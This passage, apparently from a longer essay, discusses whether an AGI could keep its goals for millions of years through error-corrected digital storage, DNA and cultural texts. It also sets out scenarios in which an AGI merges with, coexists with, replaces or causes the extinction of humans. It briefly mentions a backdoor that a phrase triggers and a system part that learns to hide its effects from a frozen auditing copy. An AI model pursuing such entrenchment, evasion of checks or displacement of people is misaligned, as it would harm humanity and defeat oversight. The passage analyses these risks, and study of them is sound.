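In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Landry's. They argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. AGI would make it possible to store complicated values digitally. Error correction would keep the record exact, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters. With these safeguards, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate intelligent action could interrupt the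 institution.

The mathematics of the storage is on their side. Suppose each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. In a single copy of the example model, about 4 million bits would go wrong every year. Now keep five copies, and once a year reset every bit to whatever the majority have. A bit is lost only if at least three of its five copies flip in the same year. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the chance is about

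10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷

For 4 trillion bits, that comes to one error in about 25,000 years. With seven copies, it is one in about 7 billion years.

This assumes that errors occur independently in each copy. A fault in the program that compares the copies, or an intruder who changed all seven, could undo the protection in a day. The calculation also covers only errors in bits, and *The Control Problem* stresses that correcting errors at one level does little to prevent them at higher levels. A model could have a hidden flaw that a certain phrase triggers, and every copy would preserve that flaw.

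An AGI could deal with some of this by keeping a frozen copy of itself and starting it every year to ask whether it approved of what the rest of the system had been doing. The copy would not have drifted, because it would have learned nothing in between. But it would know only what the system told it about the intervening years, so it might miss a part that had learned to hide its effects. Error correction therefore makes it much more plausible that goals would last than Landry's theory allows, but it doesn't guarantee that the system would act on them.

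The method also needs a medium with distinct states, so it can't protect analogue values directly. An AGI could store a digital record of them, but it would then be relying on that record to preserve them.

DNA does have distinct states, its four bases. Boudry and Friederich quote a mutation rate of at most one in 10 billion base pairs per generation for cells like ours. The example model's 2 trillion base pairs, spread over many cells, would pick up as many as 200 errors each time the cells divided. Cells repair damage by comparing the two strands of their DNA, so they cannot detect an error that both strands share. To fix such errors, the AGI would have to read the DNA, correct it on a computer and write it back.

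Cultures can preserve a text very accurately. Jewish scribes have long counted the letters of the Torah to check their copies, and scrolls from communities that lived apart for centuries differ in about nine of some 305,000 letters. Yet people who share this text disagree about how to follow it. An AGI could probably get people to preserve a statement of its goals for a very long time, but it couldn't rely on them to keep interpreting it the same way. Its branch in human culture would therefore be the first to stop being part of the same agent.

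### What writers expect to happen

Writers expect very different futures from AGI, and most of these futures require much less than Bach's claim.

| Outcome | What the AGI does in computers | What it does in living things |
|---|---|---|
| Shared planetary mind | Runs | Runs, as part of the same mind |
| Clean slate | Runs | Influences them, by removing them |
| Coexistence | Runs | Influences them, or leaves them alone |
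| Extinction through selection among machine parts | Runs | Influences them, as a side effect |

Bach hopes the AGI will integrate the organisms already here into a shared mind. He fears an AGI that "decides to start with a clean slate" and replaces them with something of its own. The efficiency objection makes the fear more plausible than the hope, at least for an AGI that mainly wants to compute. If the purpose of life is to hold off entropy, as Bach says, an AGI might also conclude that machines would do this better. It would integrate us only if it valued living minds for some other reason, and even then it might prefer to leave them as they are.

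An AGI that could leave the planet might lose almost nothing by coexisting with us. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AGI with solar panels in space could leave us all of ours. Even a very slight concern for living things might be enough for it to do so, but it would need some. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* considers whether the machines might similarly spare the last pockets of life because they had so little to gain from them. It replies that selection acts on all the parts all the time, so sceptics must explain why any place would stay off limits. One explanation is that the AGI had decided to protect that place and could enforce its decision, which brings us back to the fifth step. Boudry and Friederich mention another benign possibility, in which AI systems live in symbiosis with people without sharing all our goals.

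Human extinction has the fewest preconditions. In Landry's theory, no part of the system has to intend it, and the parts don't have to form one mind. Conflicting copies that ran only on chips and stored no data in living cells could still make the Earth too hot or too poisonous for humans.
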